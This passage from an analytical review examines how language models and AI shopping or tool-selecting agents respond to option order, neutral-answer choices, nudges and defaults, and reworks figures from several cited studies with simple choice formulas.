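When a model had no confident preference, it often chose the same letter whichever order the two options were in. In a sample of such pairs, GPT-4o mostly leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly towards "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a learned way to express indifference when the prompt allows no neutral answer. If so, averaging the results from the two orders correctly treats a model that always answers "A" as indifferent, with a 50–50 split.

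Their main example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. When the sum was $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders, choosing whichever option came first. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. They also report that, across many models, the fitted values predicted new choices markedly better after averaging over both orders.

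Both results are consistent with a simple bias towards "A". Suppose that GPT-4o valued the car at $4,000 and that the letter "A" added a bonus worth $2,000, like the default bonus in Salant and Rubinstein's example. At $3,000, the model would answer "A" in both orders, because the $1,000 gap between the options is smaller than the bonus. The gap is larger than the bonus at the other two amounts, so the model would choose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000 in either order. These assumptions reproduce all six answers, even though the model slightly prefers the car to $3,000 and so isn't indifferent between them.

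The better predictions also don't establish whether the bonus for "A" reflects indifference. That bonus helps the car in one order and the money in the other, so averaging the two orders would largely cancel it whether or not it does. The claim that models *learned* this as a strategy goes even further beyond the evidence, because neither result concerns training.

Testing more prices would help. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should prefer $3,100 to the car. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100 and at $4,000, exact indifference couldn't explain the answers, but a bonus for the letter or incomparability could. Asking it to choose between $3,000 and $3,100 would separate those two explanations. A model that can't rank a car against money should still take $3,100 in both orders, whereas a model with a large enough bonus for "A" would sometimes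 take $3,000.

Mazeika and colleagues have a stronger case when they deny that order effects show an absence of preferences. When the difference between two options was large, GPT-4o chose the same one whichever letter it had, as one would expect if the letter only broke ties and near-ties. Their averaged rankings for GPT-4o also stayed much the same when they replaced "A" and "B" with other labels or translated the questions. This supports the rankings as a whole but leaves open how to interpret the pairs where the letter affected the answer.

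### Allowing a model to answer "no preference"

If "A" stands in for "either", the next step is to allow "either" as an answer. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) did this in *Randomness, Not Representation*, as part of a wider study of whether surveys can measure a model's cultural values. They began by giving five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. In one comparison, they varied whether the scale ran from "not at all important" to "very important" or the reverse. In another, they varied whether the model answered with a number or with the words.

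Both changes shifted the models' answers, even though neither affects the meaning of a question. The shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between countries in the human answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The temperature was 0, so random sampling can explain little of this.

Khan and colleagues also had models compare cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions tested. Casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also changed the results on three dimensions. Changing the role is less clearly a change of frame, since a coach might reasonably look for different things in a letter than an employer would.

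Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality. In reply, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, using two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, its answers favored some countries over others. When a five-point scale included "no preference" as the midpoint, GPT-4o chose that option for every pair.

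This shows how much a forced choice can exaggerate a small leaning, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4o was indifferent. Khan and colleagues presented each pair in both directions and averaged the results, so a bias toward one end of the scale should have cancelled out. Something else made the countries differ on the four-point scale, possibly a weak preference. A model may also have learned to answer "no preference" because that is the socially acceptable answer to a question about whose life is worth more. A better test would use unequal numbers, since a model that values all lives equally should choose to save eleven people over ten whatever their nationality, even when the neutral answer is available.

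Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, allowed neutral answers on a larger scale, with 24 models. They compared stated and revealed preferences. A *stated* preference is a model's answer when asked which of two values matters more, such as truthfulness or privacy. A *revealed* preference is what the model chooses in a detailed dilemma where such values conflict. Some versions of the test required the model to pick a side, and others also let it answer "equal preference" or "depends".

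With those answers available, models gave a neutral response to between 48.2% and 100% of the questions about stated preferences. A forced choice would have recorded one option as preferred in each of those cases. "Equal preference" is a claim of indifference, while "depends" suggests that the question left out something the model would need to know. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "depends", and Gemma-3-4B chose "equal preference" in about 70% of cases.

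Mahajan and colleagues then ranked 16 values by each model's stated and revealed preferences and measured how well the two rankings matched. They used Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The result depended heavily on which answers they allowed:

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Match between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied greatly between models; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
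| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The rise in the middle row makes sense if forced choices mix real preferences with tie-breakers. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so letting the model answer neutrally removed the comparisons in which it had no clear view. The remaining stated preferences predicted the model's choices in the dilemmas better.

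The low values in the last row are harder to interpret because many models answered so many dilemmas neutrally that few choices were left to build a ranking from. A match near zero may therefore mean only that the ranking was unreliable, so it isn't good evidence that models act against their stated values. Mahajan and colleagues recommend that future studies include neutral answers in the analysis instead of discarding them.

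Models may also give neutral answers partly out of habit. In the dilemmas, some Mistral models chose them nearly every time, while Llama models mostly kept picking a side. We can't tell from these rates alone whether the Mistral models had fewer preferences or were just more willing to say "depends". The swap test and the small-improvement test are still needed, because they don't rely on a model's description of its own preferences.

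### Order averaging and the 50–50 result

Order averaging stops position from favouring either option, so designers also use it as a remedy. As a measurement, however, it discards information, since at least five different agents would choose each stapler half the time. The table shows how each agent would behave if it reliably noticed a small improvement to the steel stapler.

| The agent | Buys steel when it is listed first / second | After a small improvement to the steel stapler |
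|---|---|---|
| Is indifferent and takes the first option in a tie | 100% / 0% | Buys steel in both orders |
| Slightly prefers steel, but has a stronger habit of taking the first option | 100% / 0% | May still take the first option |
| Finds the two incomparable and takes the first option | 100% / 0% | May still take the first option |
| Chooses at random, whatever the options | 50% / 50% | Still chooses at random |
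| Switches between two opposite rankings | 50% / 50% | May still switch |

Reporting the two orders separately distinguishes the top three agents from the other two. A comparison with a much worse stapler can then identify the agent that chooses at random, because it would buy the worse one half the time. The agent with two rankings would avoid a stapler that comes last in both.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found evidence that some language models behave like the agent in the last row. They asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks involved judgement (which joke is funnier, and whom a runaway car should hit) and two involved facts (which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life). Every pair appeared in both orders, under four wordings and with random labels.

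The models often ranked items in circles. Given a choice of whom to sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Random variation around a single ranking can't produce a stable circle like this. If each item has one score plus independent noise, and the athlete usually beats the executive and the executive usually beats the old woman, then the athlete must beat the old woman at least as often as he beats the executive and at least as often as the executive beats her. Chawla and colleagues found significant violations of this rule for every model and task, even when they looked at one wording and one order at a time, so position and wording can't be the whole explanation.

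Several consistent rankings can produce a circle when combined. Suppose a model uses each of three rankings a third of the time: A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. It will choose A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time, and C over A two thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues fitted a formula based on this idea. Each time, the model first draws a ranking k and then chooses item i over item j with probability

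p = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + exp(−(θ(i) − θ(j))))

Here θ is an item's score in ranking k, and α is the chance that the model ignores the scores and picks at random. Including α lets us tell random choice from a near-tie, provided the same items appear in enough other comparisons.

This mixture usually predicted choices between unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. The number of rankings needed varied by model and task. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the moral dilemmas but the equivalent of about three for the jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five for the dilemmas, but that figure is less certain because the formula allowed at most five and the method was reliable only up to four on artificial data.

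If a model has several rankings, an average can mislead because a user receives a single answer. Suppose a model strongly favours the steel stapler in half its runs and the light one in the other half. Mazeika and colleagues' formula would give the two staplers nearly equal values, so the model would appear close to indifferent even though it has a strong preference in every run.

Several rankings don't always mean several sets of values, however. Four of the seven models needed more than one ranking even for the populations of American cities, where there is a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. Denver is nineteenth, so the model was consistently confused about it. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors correlated across items could look like separate rankings. They say they have no independent evidence,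 such as from the models' written reasoning, that the rankings they inferred correspond to anything in the models.

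## Do agents rely more on position when the options are nearly equal?

Experiments on shopping and tool selection mostly show that agents rely more on position when the options are nearly equal. This follows mathematically if being first always gives an option the same advantage. An agent choosing between a good stapler and one that often jams will probably buy the good one wherever it appears on the page, but if the two are about equally good, their order may determine which one it buys. However, several models behave in ways that a constant advantage can't explain.

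### Why a constant bias matters most near a tie

Suppose an agent compares a steel stapler with a light one. Let d be how much better it rates the steel one, and let b be the bonus that a product gets for coming first. When the steel stapler comes first, the agent buys it with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b)))

This is the softmax formula for two options at a temperature of 1. When the steel stapler comes second, the bonus goes to the light one, so d − b replaces d + b. With b = 0.8, the results are:

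| Difference in merit (d) | Buys steel when it is first | Buys steel when it is second | Effect of swapping the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
| 1 | 86% | 55% | 31 points |
| 2 | 94% | 77% | 17 points |
| 3 | 98% | 90% | 8 points |
| 5 | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1 point |

The same pattern holds for any positive b, because the effect of a swap is

sinh(b) / (cosh(d) + cosh(b))

where sinh(b) = (e^b − e^−b)/2 and cosh(d) = (e^d + e^−d)/2. Since cosh(d) has its lowest value at d = 0, the effect is largest at an exact tie and shrinks as either stapler pulls ahead.

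The agent's bias is the same in every row of the table. Moving the steel stapler from second place to first multiplies the odds of buying it by e^(2b), which is about 5. At a tie the odds rise from 0.45 to 2.2, and at d = 3 they rise from 9 to 45. The percentage rises less at d = 3 only because the agent was already buying the steel stapler nine times in ten when it was in second place.

A larger shift near a tie therefore doesn't show that an agent falls back on position when it can't decide. An agent that did so would have a larger b when d was small. To detect this, a researcher has to compare log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, d + b in the formula) or measure how much better the second product must be to cancel the first product's position advantage.

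Experiments can also refute the idea that the position bonus b is constant. A constant bonus would always favour the same position, and its effect would be no larger for unequal products than for equal ones.

Temperature also affects the size of the shift, because it divides both d and b. With b = 0.8, swapping the positions of two equal staplers changes the probability of choosing a given one by 38 percentage points at a temperature of 1, by 66 points at 0.5 and by almost 100 points at 0.1. At 0.1, position decides nearly every choice in which d is smaller than b and almost none of the others. At low temperatures, a small bias can therefore make an agent appear to choose by list order alone.

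When options are nearly equal, an agent may also change its choice even if the page stays the same. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of consumer AI systems, found that repeating the same request changed the products they recommended. In the example above, two runs with equal staplers would disagree 43% of the time if the order were the same and 57% of the time if it were reversed. Measuring the 38-point effect therefore takes many runs in each order.

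### Shopping with matched and unmatched products

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in over 80,000 trials. Their software, ABxLab, edits the pages of a test shop before an agent sees them. In each trial, an agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put one of the products in its basket. "Position" here means which page the agent viewed first.

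They compared three sets of product pairs. In the *unmatched* pairs, the products' ratings differed by up to 10 percentage points and their prices by up to 50%. In the second set, the ratings were equal but the prices differed. For the third, the software also made the two prices in each of those pairs equal. If position matters most near a tie, its effect should grow from each set to the next.

Ten nudges complicated the comparison. In two thirds of the trials, the software added a sentence such as "This product is a best seller!" below the title of one product. Thirty people also made 50 choices each between the unmatched products, with the same nudges. The table gives the percentage-point change in the chance of choosing a product.

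| Feature of the product | People, unmatched products | Models, unmatched products | Models, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed first | +4 | +90 for GPT-4.1 Nano; −35.4 for Claude 3.5 Haiku | Clear effect in 13 of 17 models, usually favouring the product viewed second |
| Higher rating | +5 | About +30 to +80 in 14 of 17 models | Ratings equal |
| Lower price | +9.4 | +15.2 to +34.3 in 13 of 17 models | Up to +93.2 (Llama 4 Maverick) with equal ratings |
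| Nudge | +9.9 | Strong in many models | About +10 to +60 in 14 of 17 models with equal ratings and prices |

The effects of prices and nudges roughly match what the near-tie account predicts. When the products had equal ratings, price determined far more of the choices. When prices were equal too, all ten nudges had a clear effect on average, and GPT-4o was 62.1 percentage points more likely to choose a product if the product had a nudge.

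Cherep and colleagues suggest that the models use a hierarchy, deciding by rating if they can and by price if the ratings are equal. If the models instead added up advantages, as in the formula, doubling the price gap should make them noticeably more likely to choose the cheaper product. In a separate experiment, larger price gaps made little further difference once one product was clearly cheaper, which favours the hierarchy, at least for price.

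### Models that don't fit a constant bias

The position results are less orderly. GPT-4.1 Nano followed position in every set of pairs, which a large enough constant bias can explain. A 90-point effect between equal products requires a b of about 2.9 at a temperature of 1, so a product viewed second would have to be better by 2.9 to have an even chance. GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku both had strong position effects, and they were also the two models that responded only weakly to ratings.

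Other models did not show a constant position bias, which should keep the same direction and have at least as large an effect when the products are equal as when they are not. Some favoured the product viewed first in one set of pairs and the product viewed second in another. GPT-5 favoured the first product by 16.7 points when the products were unmatched, but GPT-5 and o3 barely responded to position when the products were matched. Both also responded far more to nudges when the products were matched than when they were unmatched.

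The nudges are one possible explanation. In two thirds of the trials, one product had a sentence in its favour, which breaks the tie even when ratings and prices are equal. If GPT-5 used position only when neither product had a nudge, averaging over all the trials would reduce the effect to a third of its size. It would be useful to see the position effect for just the trials without a nudge, since only those properly test a tie.

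The unmatched products may also have been closer to a tie than they look. If one stapler has a higher rating and the other costs less, the two advantages can cancel out, or the agent may be unable to compare the staplers. Making their prices or ratings equal could then make the choice easier by removing the trade-off.

Temperature may explain part of the difference between models. Cherep and colleagues ran most models at a temperature of 0.1, but ran OpenAI's reasoning models, which include GPT-5 and o3, at 1. By the formula, the same bias would have a much smaller effect at 1. But temperature can't explain why GPT-5 responded less to position after matching, because its temperature stayed the same.

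The common shift towards the second product might come from the use of tabs. An agent that has just read the second page can buy that product without going back, so recency or convenience could break the tie. Showing both products on one page would avoid this.

These exceptions matter for predictions about markets. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates shopping agents with a formula that adds a fixed position bonus to each product's quality and price. The bonuses total 1.30, while quality and price together make a difference of about 0.15. With two products, an agent would buy the worse one about 76% of the time if that product had the better position. A fixed bonus may suit a model like GPT-4.1 Nano, but it would poorly describe GPT-5's behavior in ABxLab.

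### What the comparison with people can show

Cherep and colleagues conclude that the models are far more susceptible than people. That seems right for ratings, prices and nudges in this shop, where the measured effects average about 7 points for people, 13 for the least sensitive model and 31 for the most sensitive. The exact ratio is uncertain because the study had 30 human participants, and only nudges had an effect on them that was statistically distinguishable from zero.

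A large response can be reasonable. An agent with no other instructions has good reason to buy the cheaper of two equally rated products, and Llama 4 Maverick's 93-point preference for it may serve users better than the human sample's indecision. Some nudges also give an agent good reason to respond. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" improves the offer itself, and a claim that the review site Wirecutter recommends a product, which had the largest effect of all the nudges, is evidence about the product's quality.

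A later study, Sabbah and Acar's *Research: Traditional Marketing Doesn't Work on AI Shopping Agents* (2026), found weaker responses to sales tactics. It tested eight kinds of promotion on four models, and only ratings consistently had an effect in the same direction as for human buyers. Scarcity claims and crossed-out prices had inconsistent or negative effects. The study agrees with ABxLab about ratings. Their results on other promotions may differ because of wording, since the effects in ABxLab ranged from negligible to more than 50 points depending on the sentence used.

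ABxLab tested 17 models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so we can't tell from the study's percentages how much a current agent responds to position.

### What happens when the user states a preference

In all these trials the user had stated no preference. Cherep and colleagues then gave six of the models a one-sentence description of the user. One said that the user was on a tight budget, and another said that the user would pay more for a better product. Other descriptions raised or lowered the importance of ratings and expert recommendations.

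The user's stated preference had the strongest influence on the models' choices. When the user valued expert recommendations, the models almost always chose the recommended product and largely ignored price and rating. When the user distrusted experts, the recommendation lost nearly all its effect and sometimes counted against the product, while price and rating still mattered.

In terms of the formula, the sentence changed d. This suggests that the models were susceptible to nudges largely because they had no instruction to the contrary, not because they were unable to resist them. However, the models treated the descriptions more as all-or-nothing rules than as matters of degree. An agent given such a description may ignore everything except price, even if the user cares about price only somewhat.

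The profile results cover nudges, ratings and prices, so it is only an inference that a stated preference would also reduce position effects. A preference can reduce them only if the products differ in the respect the user mentions. If both staplers cost $12, telling the agent about a tight budget doesn't help it choose between them.

### The price of first place

A more direct way to measure a position effect is to raise the first product's price until the agent no longer favours it. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, used this method on headphones and coffee machines, in pairs matched on price, rating, number of ratings and specifications. They raised the price of one product in steps, up to 26%, and recorded the price at which the agent chose it half the time. They repeated every comparison with the products in the opposite order.

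When prices were equal and neither product had a sales message, every model chose the first product nearly every time. But for the models that responded sharply to price, a premium of at most 3.2%, or about $4 on a $130 pair of headphones, was enough to cancel this preference. For GPT-4o mini, it took a premium of 14%. For Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B, which barely responded to price, first place was worth more than 80% of the price.

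This is the clearest evidence that position can decide almost every choice between equal options but have little effect once one option is modestly better. It also shows why the share of choices is a poor measure of a bias's strength. GPT-4o's log-odds fell by about 1.1 for every 1% added to the price. If first place offset a 3% higher price for a model with that sensitivity, the position bias b would be 3.3, and the model would choose the first of two equal products 96% of the time. A 10% discount on the other product would almost always reverse the choice. A bias of this size could outweigh the 1% discounts that older models overlooked in the shop trials of Allouah and colleagues.

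Averages over many trials can hide how much an agent relies on position when the options are nearly equal. GPT-4o chose the first product in only 56.3% of all 14,976 trials, and in about 65% of the trials where the sales message was worth less than 3% of the price. Both figures include trials with large price gaps. In those trials, GPT-4o took the cheaper product, which came first half the time.

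Buecheler and colleagues conclude that agents choose the first option when they have little else to go on. Their figures for GPT-4o allow a rough check of this. Each row shows how much more one pair of headphones had to cost to cancel the effect of a sentence added to its listing, depending on whether that pair came first or second.

| Sentence added to the product | Premium when it came first | Premium when it came second | Difference |
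|---|---|---|---|
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 7.2% | 1.3% | 5.9 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 6.1% | 0.9% | 5.2 |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 16.2% | 10.1% | 6.1 |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 22.8% | 20.4% | 2.4 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 25.7% | 13.1% | 12.6 |

For GPT-4o, moving from second place to first was worth about 6% of the price with the irrelevant serial number and about the same with the claim of 10,000 customers. If GPT-4o relied on position mainly when it had little else to go on, the difference should be largest for weak sentences such as the serial number. Measured in money, position instead looks like a roughly constant bonus.

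The answer is different when bias is measured in log-odds. GPT-4o was less sensitive to price when a product carried the 10,000-customer claim, and its log-odds fell by only about 0.3 for each 1% added to the price. At that rate, half of a 6% difference corresponds to a b of 0.9, compared with 3.3 at the steeper rate. The same results therefore fit a constant bias measured in price and a shrinking bias measured in log-odds. Each row also rests on only six pairs of headphones, and sensitivity to price may appear lower just because the pairs differed.

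Buecheler and colleagues tested directly whether position's advantage depended on the price gap and found no sign that it did. But they tested only the four strongest messages, and the margins of error were wide, so the result is little evidence about weak messages.

The researchers tested older chat models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first product in about 97% of trials, whatever the message or price. They also tested Jev, a model announced in 2026 by the company TypeSafe AI, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev chose the first product in 60.1% of trials, mainly when no message distinguished the two products. Position bias therefore doesn't depend on generating an answer word by word. The format of the page may matter more. When the researchers showed a model the two products in a screenshot instead of as text, it almost always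 chose by position.

### Choosing among equivalent tools

Agents also choose among tools, such as two weather services that can both answer "What is the weather in Paris?" A developer lists the tools in the prompt, and the model picks one to call. The user rarely sees this choice or has a view on it.

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) assembled ten groups of five tools that did the same job and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once. An unbiased model would choose each tool and each position 20% of the time.

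They measured the distance from that even split in the same way for tools and for positions:

δ = ½ Σ |P(i) − 1/5|

Here P(i) is the share of choices that went to tool i, or to position i. The score is the share of choices that would have to change to make the split even. A model that always called the same tool would score ½(0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.8 for tool bias and 0 for position bias, because that tool appears equally often in every position. A model that always called the tool listed first would score 0 for tool bias and 0.8 for position bias.

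| Model | Tool bias | Position bias | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

Blankenstein and colleagues use the average as an overall measure and interpret it as the share of choices that would have to move to make the model fair. The average understates that share. A model that always called the same tool, or always called the first one listed, would average only 0.4, although four fifths of its choices would have to move. The scores of 0.377 for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 mini are therefore close to the score of a model that always chooses in one of these ways.

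The separate scores are more useful, especially for individual groups of tools. In most groups, a model either strongly favoured one tool and showed little position bias, or had no strong favourite and relied on position. In a few groups, both scores were high. For geocoding, which turns addresses into map coordinates, every model heavily favoured a single tool. For identifying languages, choices were more evenly spread. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that models rely more on position when no tool clearly dominates.

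The near-tie formula predicts this pattern, but some of it follows from how the scores are measured. A model that calls the same tool in all five rotations can't show a position bias, because its choices fall on every position equally. The two scores must therefore trade off at the extremes, even if the position bonus inside the model never changes. The results show that position affects more choices when the model has no favourite, but not that the model gives position more weight in those cases.

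The tools were also equivalent only in function. A model's choices depended most on how closely a tool's description matched the wording of the request, and most of the models favoured the same tools. A model can therefore strongly prefer one of five services that are equally good for the user, and position matters only when its preference is weak.

Larger models showed less bias than smaller ones, and a higher temperature reduced it modestly, as expected from the formula. Of the models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were already old when the study appeared, and newer models have since replaced the other general-purpose ones.

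### Model judges and close decisions

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. The judge's position bias matters because developers may train other models on its verdicts. Shi and colleagues found in *Judging the Judges* (2024) that this bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the answers and only weakly on the length of the text. Swapping the order of the answers was most likely to change the verdict when they were close in quality.

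A constant bonus would again produce this pattern. The pattern also suggests that position does less harm than the number of changed verdicts implies, because picking the slightly worse of two similar answers does little harm. But if a developer compares two nearly equal versions of a model over a thousand questions and always lists the new version first, these small errors can add up, and the judge's bias could easily decide which version wins.

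Such studies need a measure of quality that is independent of the judge's verdicts, such as an answer key or human ratings. If a judge chooses by position, averaging its verdicts over both orders makes it look evenly split. A researcher who estimates quality from those verdicts will then rate the two answers as equal because the judge followed position.

### Studies that found little position bias

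*CCD-Bench*, which offers ten culturally different answers to each dilemma, describes the effect of their order as negligible. It measures this effect with Cramér's V, which is 0 when an answer's wins are spread evenly over the ten positions and 1 when they all fall in one. The values ranged from 0.051 to 0.088, and values below 0.10 are usually considered negligible.

The effects behind these values are larger than the label suggests. The answer linked to Eastern Europe got 15.5% of its wins when it was listed first and 6.4% when it was listed eighth, so it was more than twice as likely to win in first position as in eighth. Nine of the ten kinds of answer got a disproportionately large share of their wins from first position. The exception was the answer linked to Nordic Europe, the models' clear favourite. It got 11.4% of its wins from first position, only slightly more than an even tenth,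 and its largest share, 12.7%, from fourth.

We would expect this if position had less effect on strong preferences. By our calculation from the published shares, coming first raised how often the models chose the Eastern European answer from 5.6% to about 8.7%. The same proportional increase in the odds would have raised the Nordic answer from 20.2% to about 29%, but it reached only 23%. The models probably favoured the Nordic answer strongly in some dilemmas, where its position made little difference, and rarely chose it in others. The overall effect was small, but the pattern supports the near-tie account.

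*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) fits less well with the shopping results. When agents and people chose independently from items in random order, position bias was low for most of the language models and higher for people. In ABxLab, by contrast, order shifted people's choices by only 4 points, which could be due to chance. The task may explain the difference, since people can easily look at both products when comparing two but may stop before the end of a long list.

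Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, analyzed which products shoppers inspect separately from which they choose. They compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with records of human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings than people did, and a low position on the page reduced their chance of inspecting a product less than it did for people. Unlike people, the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the page.

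Position also affects which products an agent inspects, and this effect is separate from tie-breaking. An agent that never opens the fifth stapler's page can miss it even if it is much better than the others, because the agent never learns the value of d. The near-tie formula applies only to products the agent has compared. An experiment that records only the final purchase will mix the two effects.

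Wadi and Ma found position effects in the choices themselves mainly when the models used less reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text a model generates before it acts. More effort also reduced the disadvantage of the middle listings in every model that showed one. Studies often use different effort settings, which might explain why they reach different conclusions about position in similar models.

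More reasoning could weaken the position effect in two ways. It might reduce the bonus an agent gives an option for its position, or it might reveal differences between products and so turn a near tie into a clear preference. A test with two identical staplers would separate these explanations, because the agent would have no differences to find. If more reasoning still weakened the position effect, the bonus must have shrunk.

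## What do defaults and wording do to an agent's choice?

An agent that keeps a default may be choosing well, because somebody may have set it to suit most users. To tell whether an agent is deferring sensibly or blindly, researchers need a task in which they know how good each default is.

### A game with hidden prizes

*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) used a game of this kind to compare 14 models with people who had played it in an earlier experiment. (Cherep also led the ABxLab shopping study.) Each round shows a table with a column for every basket and a row for every prize. The player can see how many points each prize is worth, but not how many of each prize a basket holds. Before picking a basket, the player can spend points to uncover cells one at a time. The player's score is the basket's points minus the points spent uncovering cells.

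Suppose prize A is worth 19 points and prize B 11. Basket 1 holds six As and five Bs, worth 169 points, and basket 2 holds four As and eight Bs, worth 164. Uncovering a cell deducts 2 points. A player who uncovers all four cells and takes basket 1 ends up with 161 points, 3 fewer than if it had taken basket 2 without uncovering any.

The researchers added four kinds of nudge:

- A *default* offers one basket at the start, which the player can accept or decline. It is always the basket with the most prizes, whatever they are worth (basket 2 in the example).
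- A *suggestion* recommends a random basket and shows one of its cells for free, either at the start or after the player has made a provisional choice.
- *Highlighting* makes the cells in one random row cheaper to uncover, at 1 point instead of 3.
- An *optimal nudge* uncovers six cells for free. A mathematical model of human search picks three of them as the most useful to see.

| What the player did | People | Models |
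|---|---|---|
| Took the default basket | 88% (51% when the game didn't offer it as a default) | 94% to 100% in seven models |
| Took a basket suggested early | 35% | Clearly more often in eight models |
| Took a basket suggested late | 25% | 42% to 77% in many models, but 7% in o3 Mini |
| Looked first at the highlighted row when another prize was worth more | 57% | 83% to 100% in eight models |

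GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ detectably from people on any of these measures.

Accepting every default without looking was close to the best strategy available, so the default results are not as bad for the models as they look. In an earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) reported that the four models that accepted every default averaged 179.5 points. People averaged 175, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing at random earns 150 points, and the best possible play earns about 184. The default helped GPT-4o Mini, which earned only 143 points without one because it spent so much on uncovering cells.

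The models also accepted the default about as readily when another basket was better, and so did people. Neither could have known which basket was better, because every cell was still hidden when the default was offered. Accepting it was a good strategy in this game, though the researchers are right that a good score can conceal how crude a strategy is.

Suggestions are a better test, since a random recommendation gives the player nothing useful beyond the free cell. Most models still followed early suggestions more than people did, and most earned less than people in these rounds. Some also abandoned a basket they had already chosen for a worse one. Favoring a highlighted row is less clearly a mistake, because a lower price is a real reason to look at it. The optimal nudges gave the player useful facts and no recommendation. They raised people's scores from 163 with six random cells to 175,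 and GPT-5's from 172 to 180, but GPT-4o Mini stayed below 140 whichever cells it saw.

### What reasoning changed

The researchers tried *chain-of-thought prompting*, which asks a model to work through a problem step by step before it acts. They also showed the models 12 games played by people. Both methods changed how some models searched, but neither removed their sensitivity to nudges.

Reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, did better when they reasoned more. GPT-5 took the default basket 99% of the time at minimal reasoning effort, but less often than people did at medium effort. It followed 64% of early suggestions at minimal effort and 60% at low effort, and at medium effort it no longer differed clearly from people. But Gemini 2.5 Pro followed misleading highlights more at medium effort than at low.

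In the default rounds, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run at low reasoning effort as at minimal, and over 100 times as much at medium. Taking the default less often was a doubtful improvement, because even perfect play earns only about four points more than accepting every default.

Cherep told Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, that such influences can't be filtered out. Developers may be able to detect and remove a deliberate attack, but every page that offers options has to present them in some way.

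### The same default in four wordings

The wording of the default stayed the same in the basket game. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts varied that wording in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (2026), using two games in which a choice that benefits one player can harm the group.

In the extraction game, four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. If they take X tokens in total, each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025X points to whoever took it. The group earns most when each player takes 11.5. A selfish player gains by taking more than that, and if all four are selfish, they settle at about 18.4 tokens each, where no player can gain by changing only their own amount. If the total exceeds 92 tokens, each token is worth a negative number of points.

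In the contribution game, four players each have 50 units of money and put between 0 and 30 into a common fund. The target is 60, so a fair share is 15. If the fund reaches the target, all the players keep all the money in their private accounts. If it falls short, they keep only 10% of it.

Seven models made a single choice in each game, with no earlier rounds and no knowledge of the other players' choices. To add a default, the researchers ended the instructions with a line such as "Your extraction this round: 26." and one of four sentences about it. They measured the default's effect as *net pull*:

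net pull = P(d when d is the default) − P(d when there is no default)

If a model has a 5% probability of choosing 26 unprompted and a 65% probability when 26 is the default, the net pull is 0.60. The researchers took these probabilities from the model's scores for the next fragment of text, so they didn't have to ask each question many times. When a model writes "26" as two fragments, they multiplied the probability of "2" by the probability of "6" following it.

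| Sentence about the default | Net pull, extraction game | Net pull, contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "This value is pre-selected for you", plus a reminder that the model can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Explicit: "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Permissive: "A value of 26 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.42 | 0.15 |
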